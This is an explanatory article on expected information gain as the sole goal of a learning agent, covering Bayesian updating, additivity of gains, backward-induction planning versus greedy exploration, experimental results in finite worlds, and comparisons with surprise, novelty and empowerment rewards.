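# Expected information gain as an agent's goal: what it guarantees with fixed memory, growing memory and no time limit

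## What does it mean to make learning an agent's goal?

Expected information gain is how much an observer will learn, on average, about something unknown from an observation. Statisticians use it to choose between possible experiments, and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to make programs explore. It can also be the only goal of an agent, meaning anything that acts on its surroundings, observes what happens and chooses its next action accordingly. Such an agent takes the action it expects to learn the most from, and what it learns serves no other purpose.

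### The loop of action and observation

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, describe such an agent as acting in a loop. In each cycle it performs an action a and then receives an observation o. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, h, and one more cycle turns h into hao. The agent is trying to learn the environment parameter, Θ, an unknown and unchanging fact about the environment. It starts with a prior, p(θ), which gives a probability to each value θ that Θ might have, and a prediction rule, p(o | ha, θ), which gives the probability of each observation if θ is the true value. The agent's model class is the set of environments to which the prior gives some probability.

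Observations turn the prior into a posterior through Bayes' rule:

p(θ | hao) = p(θ | h) × p(o | ha, θ) / p(o | ha)

The divisor is the agent's overall prediction, an average over the values of θ weighted by its current belief in each. A value of θ that predicted the observation better than this average gains probability, and one that predicted it worse loses probability. Choosing an action does not by itself change the belief.

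For example, an agent's only action might be to toss a coin of unknown bias Θ, the probability that it lands heads. The prior is uniform, so every bias between 0 and 1 is equally credible at the start. If the first toss comes up heads, the posterior density is 2θ, so a bias near 1 becomes about twice as credible as before and a bias of exactly 0 is ruled out. The agent's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

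The agent can learn only what its model class can represent. As Sun and colleagues point out, the prediction rule need not match the real dynamics of the environment, and if the rule depends only on whether θ is positive or negative, the agent will learn only the sign of θ. The coin example has the same limitation. If a machine produced heads and tails in strict alternation, the agent would become nearly certain that the bias is one half. It would never detect the alternation, because no coin in its model class alternates.

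### Measuring what an observation teaches

Information theory supplies the units. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X measures how uncertain it is on average:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A toss of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss with a 2/3 chance of heads has about 0.92 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

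The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

For a continuous quantity such as the coin's bias, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode samples from p with a code designed for q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. An agent's information gain is the divergence from its earlier belief to its later one, which for a single cycle is KL(p(θ | hao) ‖ p(θ | h)).

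Mutual information measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

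Before acting, the agent cannot know which observation will come, so it averages the information gain over the possible ones, each weighted by its predicted probability p(o | ha). This average is the expected information gain of the action. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior inside the logarithm equals p(o, θ | ha) / (p(o | ha) p(θ | h)), the joint probability of observation and parameter over the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives the mutual information between the observation O and Θ:

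expected information gain of a = I(O; Θ | ha)

An action is worth taking, by this standard, exactly to the extent that its result depends on the thing the agent wants to know.

Symmetry then makes the quantity much easier to compute. As Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, explains, it equals the entropy of the predicted observation minus the average entropy the observation would still have if θ were known. For the first toss of the coin the agent predicts heads and tails with equal probability, an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the bias were known to be θ, the entropy of the toss would be −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The integral of θ log θ from 0 to 1 is −1/4, so each of the two terms averages 1/4 under the uniform prior, and together they make 1/2. The expected information gain of the first toss is therefore

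log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats ≈ 0.28 bits

Calculating directly from the posterior gives the same result. After heads, the posterior density is 2θ, and the divergence from the uniform density to 2θ is also log 2 − 1/2. By symmetry, tails gives the same value. The general formula that Sun and colleagues use for learning the probabilities of any finite set of outcomes also reduces to this value.

So the one bit of uncertainty about how the coin will land consists of 0.28 bits from ignorance about the coin and 0.72 bits from chance in the toss. Foster cautions that this split depends on the model. In a richer model that included, say, the force of the thumb, some of that chance would count as ignorance too.

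### Information for a decision and information for itself

Most reasons for wanting information are practical. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and sometimes expects to do better.

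Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the observation would have result k. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all results, so their best expected utility is max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each result, which gives Σ_k max_j f(j, k). A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal when a single act is at least as good as any other whatever the result. Torsell finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

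Suppose the agent with the coin must call the next toss, winning one unit if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. With no evidence it expects to break even. One free practice toss raises the chance of a correct call to 2/3 and the expected winnings to 1/3. A second practice toss adds nothing. If it agrees with the first the agent calls the same side as before, and if it disagrees either call is as good as the other, so sticking with the first result is never a mistake. Yet the second toss carries an expected 0.20 bits about the bias. An agent that wants to win the bet has no reason to watch it, and an agent that wants to know the coin does. (A third toss would help the bettor again, to 2/5, while the expected information per toss goes on falling, to 0.15 bits.)

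Some of the conditions on Good's theorem carry over to the pure learner. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that a "free" observation uses no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity, and that it must not affect whatever the success of the acts depends on. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates how an observation can do so with a film scene in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Skyrms adds that the decision-maker must expect to update correctly and then to choose well.

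Ahmed and Salow go further and offer a counterexample. The hand of an unmarked clock is at one of 60 positions, and a glance locates it only to within one position on either side. If the position is odd, two of the three remaining possibilities are even, so the glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely. The reverse happens if the position is even. Anyone who looks before buying a 60-cent bet on "odd" or "even" that pays a dollar will buy the losing one. The example depends on the disputed premise that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly which evidence they have received. The formula for expected information gain assumes the opposite, since it averages over observations that the agent can tell apart.

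Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for an external reward, from intrinsic motivation, which means doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) takes these definitions from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. A pupil who does mathematics homework for the grade is extrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it out of interest is intrinsically motivated. Extrinsic motivation can also come from inside the agent. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classes hunger as extrinsic because a hungry agent searches in order to get food.

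The distinction grew out of findings that did not fit Clark Hull's older theory, which held that all motivation derives from bodily needs such as hunger and pain. Barto recounts that, under some conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats would cross electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals' curiosity also persisted after exploring stopped leading to food, whereas a habit learned through food rewards should have faded.

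Barto argues that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, allows for intrinsic motivation even though the reward comes from the environment. In his account, the "agent" is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The rest of the animal or robot, including whatever computes the reward, belongs to that part's environment, so the reward can be a measure of learning as easily as a score in a game. Aubret and colleagues write the usual arrangement as a weighted sum of an intrinsic and an extrinsic reward. An agent whose only goal is to learn is the case in which the extrinsic weight is zero. Unlike a game score, its reward for the same event changes with experience. For example, tossing a coin is worth 0.28 bits the first time and 0.20 the second.

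### From the design of experiments to a learning agent

Expected information gain is older than any of these agents. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". In Bayesian experimental design, the field that grew from this work, researchers choose the experiment with the greatest expected information gain. Foster lists uses in psychology, neuroscience, pharmacology and astronomy, where researchers have used the method to schedule observations of a star to determine its planet's orbit.

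Lindley measured the information from a result as the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that the Kullback–Leibler divergence leads to the same expected value. For a single result the two can differ even in sign, as the second toss of the coin shows when the first was heads:

| Second toss | Probability | Information gain (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
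| Heads | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tails contradicts what the agent had begun to believe and makes it less sure of the bias, so the entropy rises. But the agent's belief has still changed a lot, and the divergence measures that change.

Foster also explains how valuing information for its own sake fits into ordinary decision theory. In Lindley's 1972 framework, the experimenter assigns a utility to each combination of design, result and true parameter, and picks the design with the highest expected utility. If the utility is the information gain, the expected utility is Lindley's 1956 measure. A pure learner is then an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function does not include money or comfort, and all it gives up by making an observation is the chance to learn something else.

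An experimenter usually decides what to measure and then measures it. An agent's actions also change its situation, and it may have to travel before it can learn anything. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) treats choosing what to measure and getting there as one problem, by making learning progress the reward in Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which action in each state leads to the most reward over time. The agent counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and turned the counts into estimated probabilities. Its reward after every step was how much the estimates had just changed.

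Storck and colleagues tested the agent in a world of 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states, every action had a fixed result. In the other state, every action led to a random state, so nearly everything there was to learn was in that one state. The true probabilities had a total entropy of about 460.5 nats. To build a model with an entropy of 459 nats, random exploration needed 1.6 billion steps and the curious agent needed 26 million. In a smaller world of ten states, the curious agent did far worse than random exploration for the first few thousand steps, while it was still finding where there was something to learn. It ended with about a third of random exploration's error.

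The agent in these experiments had only its current best estimates, with no prior or posterior, so its reward was not yet information gain in the Bayesian sense. In the coin example, the agent estimates the probability of heads as 1 after one head, so a second head changes nothing and earns no reward, whereas a Bayesian agent gains 0.10 bits. Sun and colleagues supplied the Bayesian version in 2011, along with a way to plan for it over many steps. The idea is still in use, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards agents for information about the unknown dynamics of their environment. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) reports that the Bayesian objective gives the fastest convergence on the true dynamics but is hard to implement. Part of the difficulty, which Foster also describes for experiments, is that an exact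 calculation requires a new posterior for every possible result.

### What the designer has to fix

A designer who tells an agent to maximise information gain must also specify what the information is about, where the agent stores it and when it is counted.

Changing only what the information is about can completely change the agent's behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the information is about the state of the world, each throw yields ln 6 nats, about 2.6 bits, indefinitely, so the agent may never leave the die. If it is about the parameters of the agent's model, the throws yield less and less. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes Lindley's measure, which concerns the parameter, from the information a sample gives about future observations. By elementary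 calculation, the first toss of the coin gives 1 bit about which face is now up, 0.28 bits about the bias and 0.08 bits about how the next toss will fall.

The formulas describe an agent that keeps its posterior intact from one cycle to the next. For the coin, it need only store the number of heads and the number of tails, though these counts grow without limit. An agent that saw the toss and immediately forgot it would have received 0.28 bits and retained none. Retained information is the mutual information between Θ and the contents of memory at a given time. Once memory runs out, it can be much less than the information the agent has received.

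A designer can credit the expected gain before an action or the actual gain after it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes both, and computes the gain retrospectively for agents that learn a compressed model of their world. A designer can also wait until the end and compare the final belief with the prior. Suppose the coin lands heads and then tails. Before the first toss, the expected gain from both tosses is 0.48 bits. The actual gains are 0.28 bits from the first toss and 0.38 bits from the second, or 0.66 bits in total. But the second toss reverses much of the change in belief from the first, so the final belief is only 0.18 bits from the uniform prior.

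## How does an agent plan to gain the most information?

In the coin example, the agent expects to gain 0.28 bits from the first toss, 0.20 bits from the second and 0.48 bits from the two together. The first two figures sum to the third because information gain is additive in expectation, so an agent can compare long courses of action by calculating the value of one step at a time.

### Gains add up on average

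Sun and colleagues prove the property for three histories, each of which continues the one before: h, then h′, then h″. Let g(h″ ‖ h) be the information gain from h to h″, which is KL(p(θ | h″) ‖ p(θ | h)). An agent that has reached h′ does not yet know h″, so it averages over the possible continuations:

E[g(h″ ‖ h)] = g(h′ ‖ h) + E[g(h″ ‖ h′)]

The proof starts by writing the ratio of the last belief to the first as the ratio of the last to the middle, multiplied by the ratio of the middle to the first. The logarithm of this product is a sum of two terms, one for the step from h′ to h″ and one for the step from h to h′.

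The average of the first part is E[g(h″ ‖ h′)] by definition. In the second part, the logarithm does not contain h″, so only the weights p(θ | h″) depend on how the history continues. Their average is p(θ | h′), because Bayes' rule gives p(o | ha) × p(θ | hao) = p(θ | h) × p(o | ha, θ), and summing over every possible observation o leaves p(θ | h). An agent can therefore never expect its belief in a particular θ to rise or fall. With the averaged weights, the second part becomes g(h′ ‖ h), which completes the proof.

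The coin shows what the word "average" is doing here. Suppose that the first toss was heads:

| Second toss | Probability | Sum of the two gains (bits) | Final belief's divergence from the prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The sum is too small after heads and too large after tails, and the two errors cancel exactly.

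The same holds for a series of experiments. A policy is a rule that picks each experiment based on earlier results. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* that a policy's total expected information gain is the expected sum of the gains from the separate experiments. One can therefore score a policy by comparing the prior with the final posterior, without computing the posteriors in between.

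### Working backwards from the last action

Sun and colleagues define the curiosity Q-value of an action as the information the agent expects from its next τ actions if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. With one action left, this is simply the expected information gain of the action, written ḡ(a ‖ h). With more actions left, additivity splits the value into what the action itself teaches and what the agent can expect to learn from the situation it ends up in. An agent that always chooses the best action has these values:

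q_1(h, a) = ḡ(a ‖ h)

q_τ(h, a) = ḡ(a ‖ h) + E[v_(τ−1)(hao)]

v_τ(h) = max_a q_τ(h, a)

The agent plans by backward induction. It works out the best last action for every history it might have by then, uses the values of those actions to find the best second-to-last action, and continues until it reaches the present. Proposition 1 of the paper states that no policy has a higher expected information gain than the resulting one over a fixed lifetime of T actions.

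The proof is by induction on the number of actions left. With one action left, the best choice is the action with the largest expected gain. Suppose that no policy beats v_τ when τ actions are left. With τ + 1 left, any rival policy chooses a first action, perhaps at random, and then continues in a way that is worth at most v_τ. Its value is therefore at most an average over first actions, which cannot exceed the value of the best one, v_{τ+1}. Gains add up, and later actions cannot change what the agent has already learned, so the plan that maximises the remaining expected gain also maximises the expected gain over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore has no reason to abandon its original plan.

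The proposition concerns an average that the agent computes from its own predictions. If the true environment lies outside the model class, the policy is still optimal under those predictions, but the agent is not guaranteed to learn more than it would with a cruder rule.

### Why the gains are not ordinary rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a recursion of the same form for reward. *VIME* (2016), a paper on exploration with neural networks, describes the common practice of using the information gain of each step as an intrinsic reward, so that a standard learning algorithm can replace planning. Sun and colleagues point out that information gains can be added up only in advance, whereas ordinary rewards can also be added up after the agent receives them, and their total never falls if none is negative. Once the agent knows what it has observed, the sum of its information gains no longer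 measures how far its belief has moved, because later evidence can move the belief back towards the prior.

They illustrate this with 1,000 independent samples from a distribution over three outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The learner starts with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. This prior is equivalent to 50 imaginary earlier observations divided equally among the outcomes, so the learner begins fairly confident that all three are equally likely. The sum of the one-step gains rises with every sample, while the divergence between the current belief and the prior fluctuates, and the gap between the two becomes large.

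A simple calculation shows that if the 1,000 samples fell exactly in the expected proportions, the one-step gains would sum to about 2.8 nats, whatever the order of the samples, but the final belief would be about 10.8 nats from the prior. As after two heads, the sum is smaller because most of the evidence pushes the belief in one direction, and many small steps in the same direction produce a total divergence much greater than the sum of their individual divergences.

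Lindley's measure, the fall in entropy, adds up along every history because the entropies at intermediate steps cancel. An agent that plans with this measure will choose the same policy as one that plans with the divergence, since the two are equal in expectation. Sun and colleagues caution that other measures of learning may not add up even on average.

### When the most informative next step is a mistake

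A greedy agent, which takes whichever action has the largest expected gain now, can miss larger gains that take more than one step to reach. Suppose the agent is in a hall with the coin and a door. The door leads to a room with a dial that points to one of eight equally likely numbers. The agent learns nothing by going through the door, because it already knows what will happen. Reading the dial gives it log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and reading it again gives nothing.

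With one action left, tossing the coin gains an expected 0.28 bits and going through the door gains 0, so the agent should toss. With two left, tossing twice gains an expected 0.48 bits, while the door followed by the dial gains 3. With three left, the best plan is to toss once and then go to the dial, for an expected 3.28 bits. The best action in the hall depends on how many actions are left.

A greedy agent never goes through the door, however long it lives, because another toss always has some expected gain and going through the door has none. In a lifetime of ten actions, the greedy agent expects to learn 1.23 bits, while the planner expects to learn 4.11 bits from eight tosses and one reading of the dial. The greedy agent would need well over a hundred tosses to learn as much as it could from one reading of the dial.

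Greedy planning can also fail in problems that don't involve movement. Foster and colleagues give the example of placing two breakpoints on a line to make the segments as equal as possible. A greedy planner considers only the next breakpoint, so it puts the first in the middle. The second then leaves segments of a quarter, a quarter and a half. The best positions are at one third and two thirds. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) describes the greedy method as backward induction cut off after one stage.

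A greedy agent sometimes makes a choice it cannot undo. Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, simulated a world with two states and two actions. In the first state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the second state, which it can never leave. The greedy agent moved at once, so it never learned what the other action did in the first state. Random exploration did better because, on average, it spent slightly longer in the first state. The planning agent stayed for six steps, left on the seventh and spent the rest of its 20 steps in the second state.

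*An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) generalises the lesson. Its agents choose greedily from a list of permitted actions that changes over time. Any action that leads straight into a trap is forbidden until a set moment. In a grid of 16 squares with a trap in one corner and a limit of 200 steps, the agent stays out of the trap for the first 185. In ordinary tasks on such grids, the aim is to find the shortest path to a goal. Loxley compares exploration to finding the longest path, because the aim is to see everything else before reaching the trap, which only a time-dependent policy can achieve.

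Planning is easier in both papers than it would be for an agent with only one life. Loxley and Sommer's planner tries out possible futures on a simulator of the true environment, and Loxley simulates many complete lives to find when the agent should enter a trap. The results show what good exploration looks like when traps exist, but not how an agent that has never seen a trap could recognise one.

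### What exact planning costs

An agent using backward induction has to consider every action, every observation that might follow it, every action after that, and so on. Sun and colleagues say the amount of computation is proportional to (n_o × n_a)^τ, where n_o is the number of possible observations, n_a the number of actions and τ the number of steps. With ten observations, four actions and ten steps, there are 40¹⁰ branches, or about 10 million billion.

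One remedy is to do the computation in advance. Foster and colleagues train a neural network on simulated experiments until it can use the results so far to propose the next experiment in milliseconds. Training takes a lot of computation, so the method suits cases such as an adaptive questionnaire that many people will answer. Sun and colleagues instead look for a class of environments in which a much faster calculation comes close to the exact one.

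Their environments are finite and Markovian, with S states, A actions, and next-state probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees which state it is in but has to learn those probabilities. It starts with a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, so all its knowledge fits in a table of counts, α(s, a, s′). To predict where action a will lead from state s, it divides each count by the total for that pair. After each real move, it adds 1 to the matching count.

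For a pair whose counts are n_1, …, n_S and sum to n, the expected information gain of one more try is, in nats,

ḡ = log n − ψ(n + 1) − Σ (n_s / n) × [log n_s − ψ(n_s + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large n it is close to log n. Sun and colleagues prove that ḡ is always less than (S − 1) / 2n. If there are three or more possible next states, it is also always greater than some positive constant divided by n, which depends on the prior. The gain from repeating an action therefore declines in proportion to 1/n, whatever the agent happens to observe. The hundredth try of an action is worth roughly a tenth of the tenth, and no try is ever worth nothing. (The total over an endless life can be infinite for this reason, so from here on Sun and colleagues use a discount factor γ.)

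Exact planning is expensive because the counts change along every imagined future. The approximation holds them fixed while the agent plans:

q̃(s, a) = ḡ(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max_a′ q̃(s′, a′)

The agent treats its current estimates as the true probabilities and its current expected gains as fixed rewards. This gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which dynamic programming can solve in time polynomial in S and A. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, updates its counts and solves the problem again.

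The approximation overestimates the value of repetition. With fixed beliefs, two tosses of the coin appear to be worth 0.28 bits each, or 0.56 in total, instead of 0.48. This mistake matters less as the agent tries everything more often, because each new observation then changes its beliefs less. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the Q-value is at most K/c², where c is the total count of the state-action pair that the agent knows least about, and K depends only on S and γ. They also prove that c keeps growing if the agent can get from any state to any other. The error then vanishes even relative to the Q-values, which shrink roughly in proportion to 1/c. In an environment with two unconnected parts, the counts in one of them would never rise, so the bound would never tighten.

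The guarantee is weakest at the beginning, when c is small and there is most to learn. The bound alone therefore cannot show that the method explores well early on, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

Larger systems have the same problem with repetition. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan inside a learned neural model and score each imagined step separately. Such an agent may plan to revisit one puzzling junction repeatedly, counting the same discovery each time. The paper's remedy applies the additivity rule by crediting each imagined step only for what the earlier steps of the plan would not already have revealed, measured by how far several copies of the model disagree. In one set of procedurally generated rooms, the corrected agent completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore, which uses the same models but scores steps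 separately. It was also the only one of the seven methods to finish in the top group on all twelve tasks, though on one task a method based on the variety of states visited had about twice as many successes. The new reward also gives less weight to disagreements that are small compared with the noise in the predictions, so the correction for repetition may not explain the whole improvement.

### A corridor between two places worth exploring

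Sun and colleagues tested their approximation in a world of 60 states. Five states at each end form a tightly connected group with randomly generated transition probabilities. A corridor of 50 states joins the groups, and the agent's two actions have deterministic effects there. Each prior spreads a total count of 1 evenly over all 60 possible next states. The agent can learn a lot at either end but much less in the corridor, which it has to cross to reach the second group.

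They compared four agents:

- One chose actions at random.
- One used Q-learning, with the information gain it had just received as its reward.
- One was greedy.
- One used the dynamic programming approximation.

In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the random agent kept wandering back and forth in the corridor and had trouble getting through it. The Q-learner never left the group it started in. The greedy agent and the planner both travelled between the two ends, and the planner gained clearly more information than the others, especially early on.

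The Q-learner's failure shows how much it matters whether the reward is the expected or the realised gain. A simple calculation from the formulas gives a gain of 4.5 bits for the first move along the corridor from a given state. The agent's prior is so open that, after this one result, it still gives other results a probability of about one half, so it expects 2.5 bits from repeating the action. It gains only 0.27 bits, because the corridor is perfectly reliable and the same thing happens again. An agent guided by expected gain would still have a reason to test the corridor. If the agent is rewarded only for realised gain, it soon finds the corridor worthless, while the random transitions in its own group continue to produce rewards.

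The experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement, because Sun and colleagues designed the world themselves and present a single typical run, without averages over many worlds. The corridor is also easy for a greedy agent because its transitions are all equally reliable. The agent takes whichever action it has tried less often, and this eventually gets it across.

### Which worlds reward planning

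Little and Sommer (2013) run a broader test in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*. Their agents also learn the transition probabilities of a finite world. They measure success by missing information, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the agent's estimates, summed over all state-action pairs.

Each agent maximises predicted information gain (PIG). For each possible result of an action, the agent uses a divergence to measure how much its prediction for that state and action would change, then averages over the results. Little and Sommer prove that PIG equals the expected fall in missing information if the agent's prior is correct.

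PIG resembles expected information gain, but it compares predictions instead of beliefs about Θ. In the coin example, the first toss has a PIG of 0.08 bits, the information it gives about the next toss, while its expected information gain is 0.28 bits. The expected information gain also drops by 0.08 bits from the first toss to the second. PIG always equals the amount by which one observation is expected to reduce the information gain of the next, so it falls faster than expected information gain, roughly as 1/n². The experiments therefore test the value of planning with a goal closely related to the pure learner's.

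Little and Sommer generated 200 worlds of each of three kinds, and gave the agents the correct prior for each kind:

- In Dense Worlds, every action can lead to every state, with random probabilities.
- Mazes have 36 rooms and unreliable moves in four directions. Thirty transporters hidden in the walls all lead to the same room.
- In 1-2-3 Worlds, the first action always leads to one particular state, the second to either of two with equal probability, and the third to any of three.

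Little and Sommer used random actions as a lower benchmark and, as an upper one, an "unembodied" agent that could jump to any state before each action. A greedy strategy is optimal for the unembodied agent because no action affects what it can try next. Their "embodiment index" is the relative difference between the areas under the learning curves of this agent and an ordinary greedy one. It measures how much an agent's learning is hampered by having to act from its current state.

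Their planning agent works much like Sun and colleagues' agent. It plans ten steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, and it holds its estimates and the PIG of every action fixed while planning.

| World | States | Actions | Embodiment index | Greedy compared with random | Benefit of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 10 | 4 | 0.02 | No better | None: all near the maximum |
| Mazes | 36 | 4 | 2.59 | No better | Large |
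| 1-2-3 Worlds | 10 | 3 | 1.27 | Better | Moderate |

Planning helped most in environments where the agent's location mattered most. In a Dense World, an agent soon reaches every part of it, whatever it does. In a Maze, the transporters keep returning the agent to the same room, and a greedy agent that knows exactly which next action is most informative learns no faster than one that acts at random.

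The planner also learned the structured worlds better than three older methods: choosing the action least often taken, heading for the least visited states, and the Q-learning method of Storck and colleagues. The Q-learning method did worse than random at first and caught up later, as it had in Storck and colleagues' own experiments. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reports separate tests of that method's learning algorithm and its reward. Q-learning did no better when the reward was PIG. When the planner used the reward of Storck and colleagues, it matched the PIG planner in Mazes but not in 1-2-3 Worlds. So in Mazes, the method's weakness was Q-learning, not its reward.

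A planner has to rely on a model that it is still learning. To test how much this hurts its plans, Little and Sommer let another agent plan with the true transition probabilities. That agent learned faster only in Mazes, and its advantage was small compared with what planning had gained over choosing actions greedily. The planner with the learned model may have been helped by a correct prior. Little and Sommer report that agents in Dense Worlds and Mazes could also explore efficiently while estimating one parameter of the prior, but they leave the effects of a false prior to future work.

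### Do faster learners do better at tasks?

None of these agents explores for the sake of a later task, but Little and Sommer tested whether the agents' knowledge was useful for one. They interrupted the agents at several points and had each use its own model to work out how to solve two kinds of problem. One was to get from a given state to another as quickly as possible. The other was to collect as much reward as possible in 100 steps, with rewards scattered at random over the states. They then calculated how well each solution would work in the actual environment, compared with the best possible one.

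Leaving aside the benchmark agents with special powers, the PIG planner was the only strategy in the leading group for both kinds of task in all three kinds of world. It even beat BOSS, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explored by setting itself one destination after another and so had practised navigation throughout. Little and Sommer rank the strategies by average performance. Their ranking shows that the PIG planner, the fastest learner, was reliably among the best, but it is weaker evidence of how much a user of its model would gain.

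Loxley and Sommer give a case in which the difference is drastic. They added 98 states to their two-state world and then set a task in which the agent could leave the first state at a one-off cost of 2 or use the other action at a cost of 1 each time. The other action never leads out, but the model of an agent that has hardly tried it may still give it some chance of doing so. The planner had tried it six times, and its model led it to leave, for a total cost of 2. The greedy and random explorers' models led them to keep using the other action, for a total discounted cost of 100. The same happened to an agent that was free to jump between states, because it had spread its exploration over the 98 added states, which were irrelevant to the task. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the planner used a simulator during exploration, and the task depends on exactly the fact that the other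 agents had neglected.

Later work has applied this approach to larger and more realistic systems. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) had an iCub humanoid robot learn a model of its own movements by maximising information gain in real time. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) compared planning to find novelty with rewarding an agent after it finds novelty by chance. Their planner was at least ten times as efficient as strong competitors in partly random worlds with a finite number of states.

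## Why reward information gain and not surprise, novelty or control?

Many curiosity-driven programs reward something other than information gain, usually because it is easier to compute. Some of these substitutes work well until the agent meets something random. The standard test is a screen of random noise, often called the noisy TV. The next picture is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for unpredictability keeps watching even after it knows how likely each picture is and has nothing left to learn. The simplest example of the same problem is a coin that the agent knows to be fair.

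### Six other rewards, a coin and a light switch

The surprise of an observation is −log p(o | ha), which is large if the agent gave the observation a low probability. Programs that predict numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, usually measure prediction error instead, which is the distance between prediction and outcome. Every toss of the known coin gives 1 bit of surprise but 0 bits of information gain, because the agent's belief about the bias does not change. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the surprise it expects, H(O | ha), so it values each toss at 1 bit.

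A novelty reward depends on how often the agent has done something before. A common form is 1/N(s, a), where N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. This reward falls with every toss, but it starts at 1 even though the agent already knows all there is to know about the coin. The reward also depends on what the agent counts. A screen of 100 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, so an agent that counts pictures will find nearly every picture new for as long as it watches.

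Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time. The known coin yields none, since the error stays the same. The drawback of this reward is that it has to be calculated from past errors. An agent that has never read the dial in the earlier example has no errors to compare, but it can use its prior to calculate the expected information gain from reading it.

Empowerment measures control. It is the largest mutual information between action and next state that any way of choosing actions can achieve:

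empowerment of s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

An agent can't influence how the coin lands, so the coin gives it 0 bits of empowerment. A light switch with two reliable positions gives it 1 bit.

Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience. This quantity combines a preference for certain observations with the information an observation gives about the world's hidden state. If the hidden state is the face the coin will show, seeing the coin gives 1 bit of information about it.

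The table shows the average value of each reward on the hundredth coin toss and the hundredth use of the switch, when the agent knows both perfectly.

| Reward | Known fair coin | Known light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, or expected entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Novelty count | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the hidden state | 1 bit | 0 bits |
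| Information gain about Θ | 0 bits | 0 bits |

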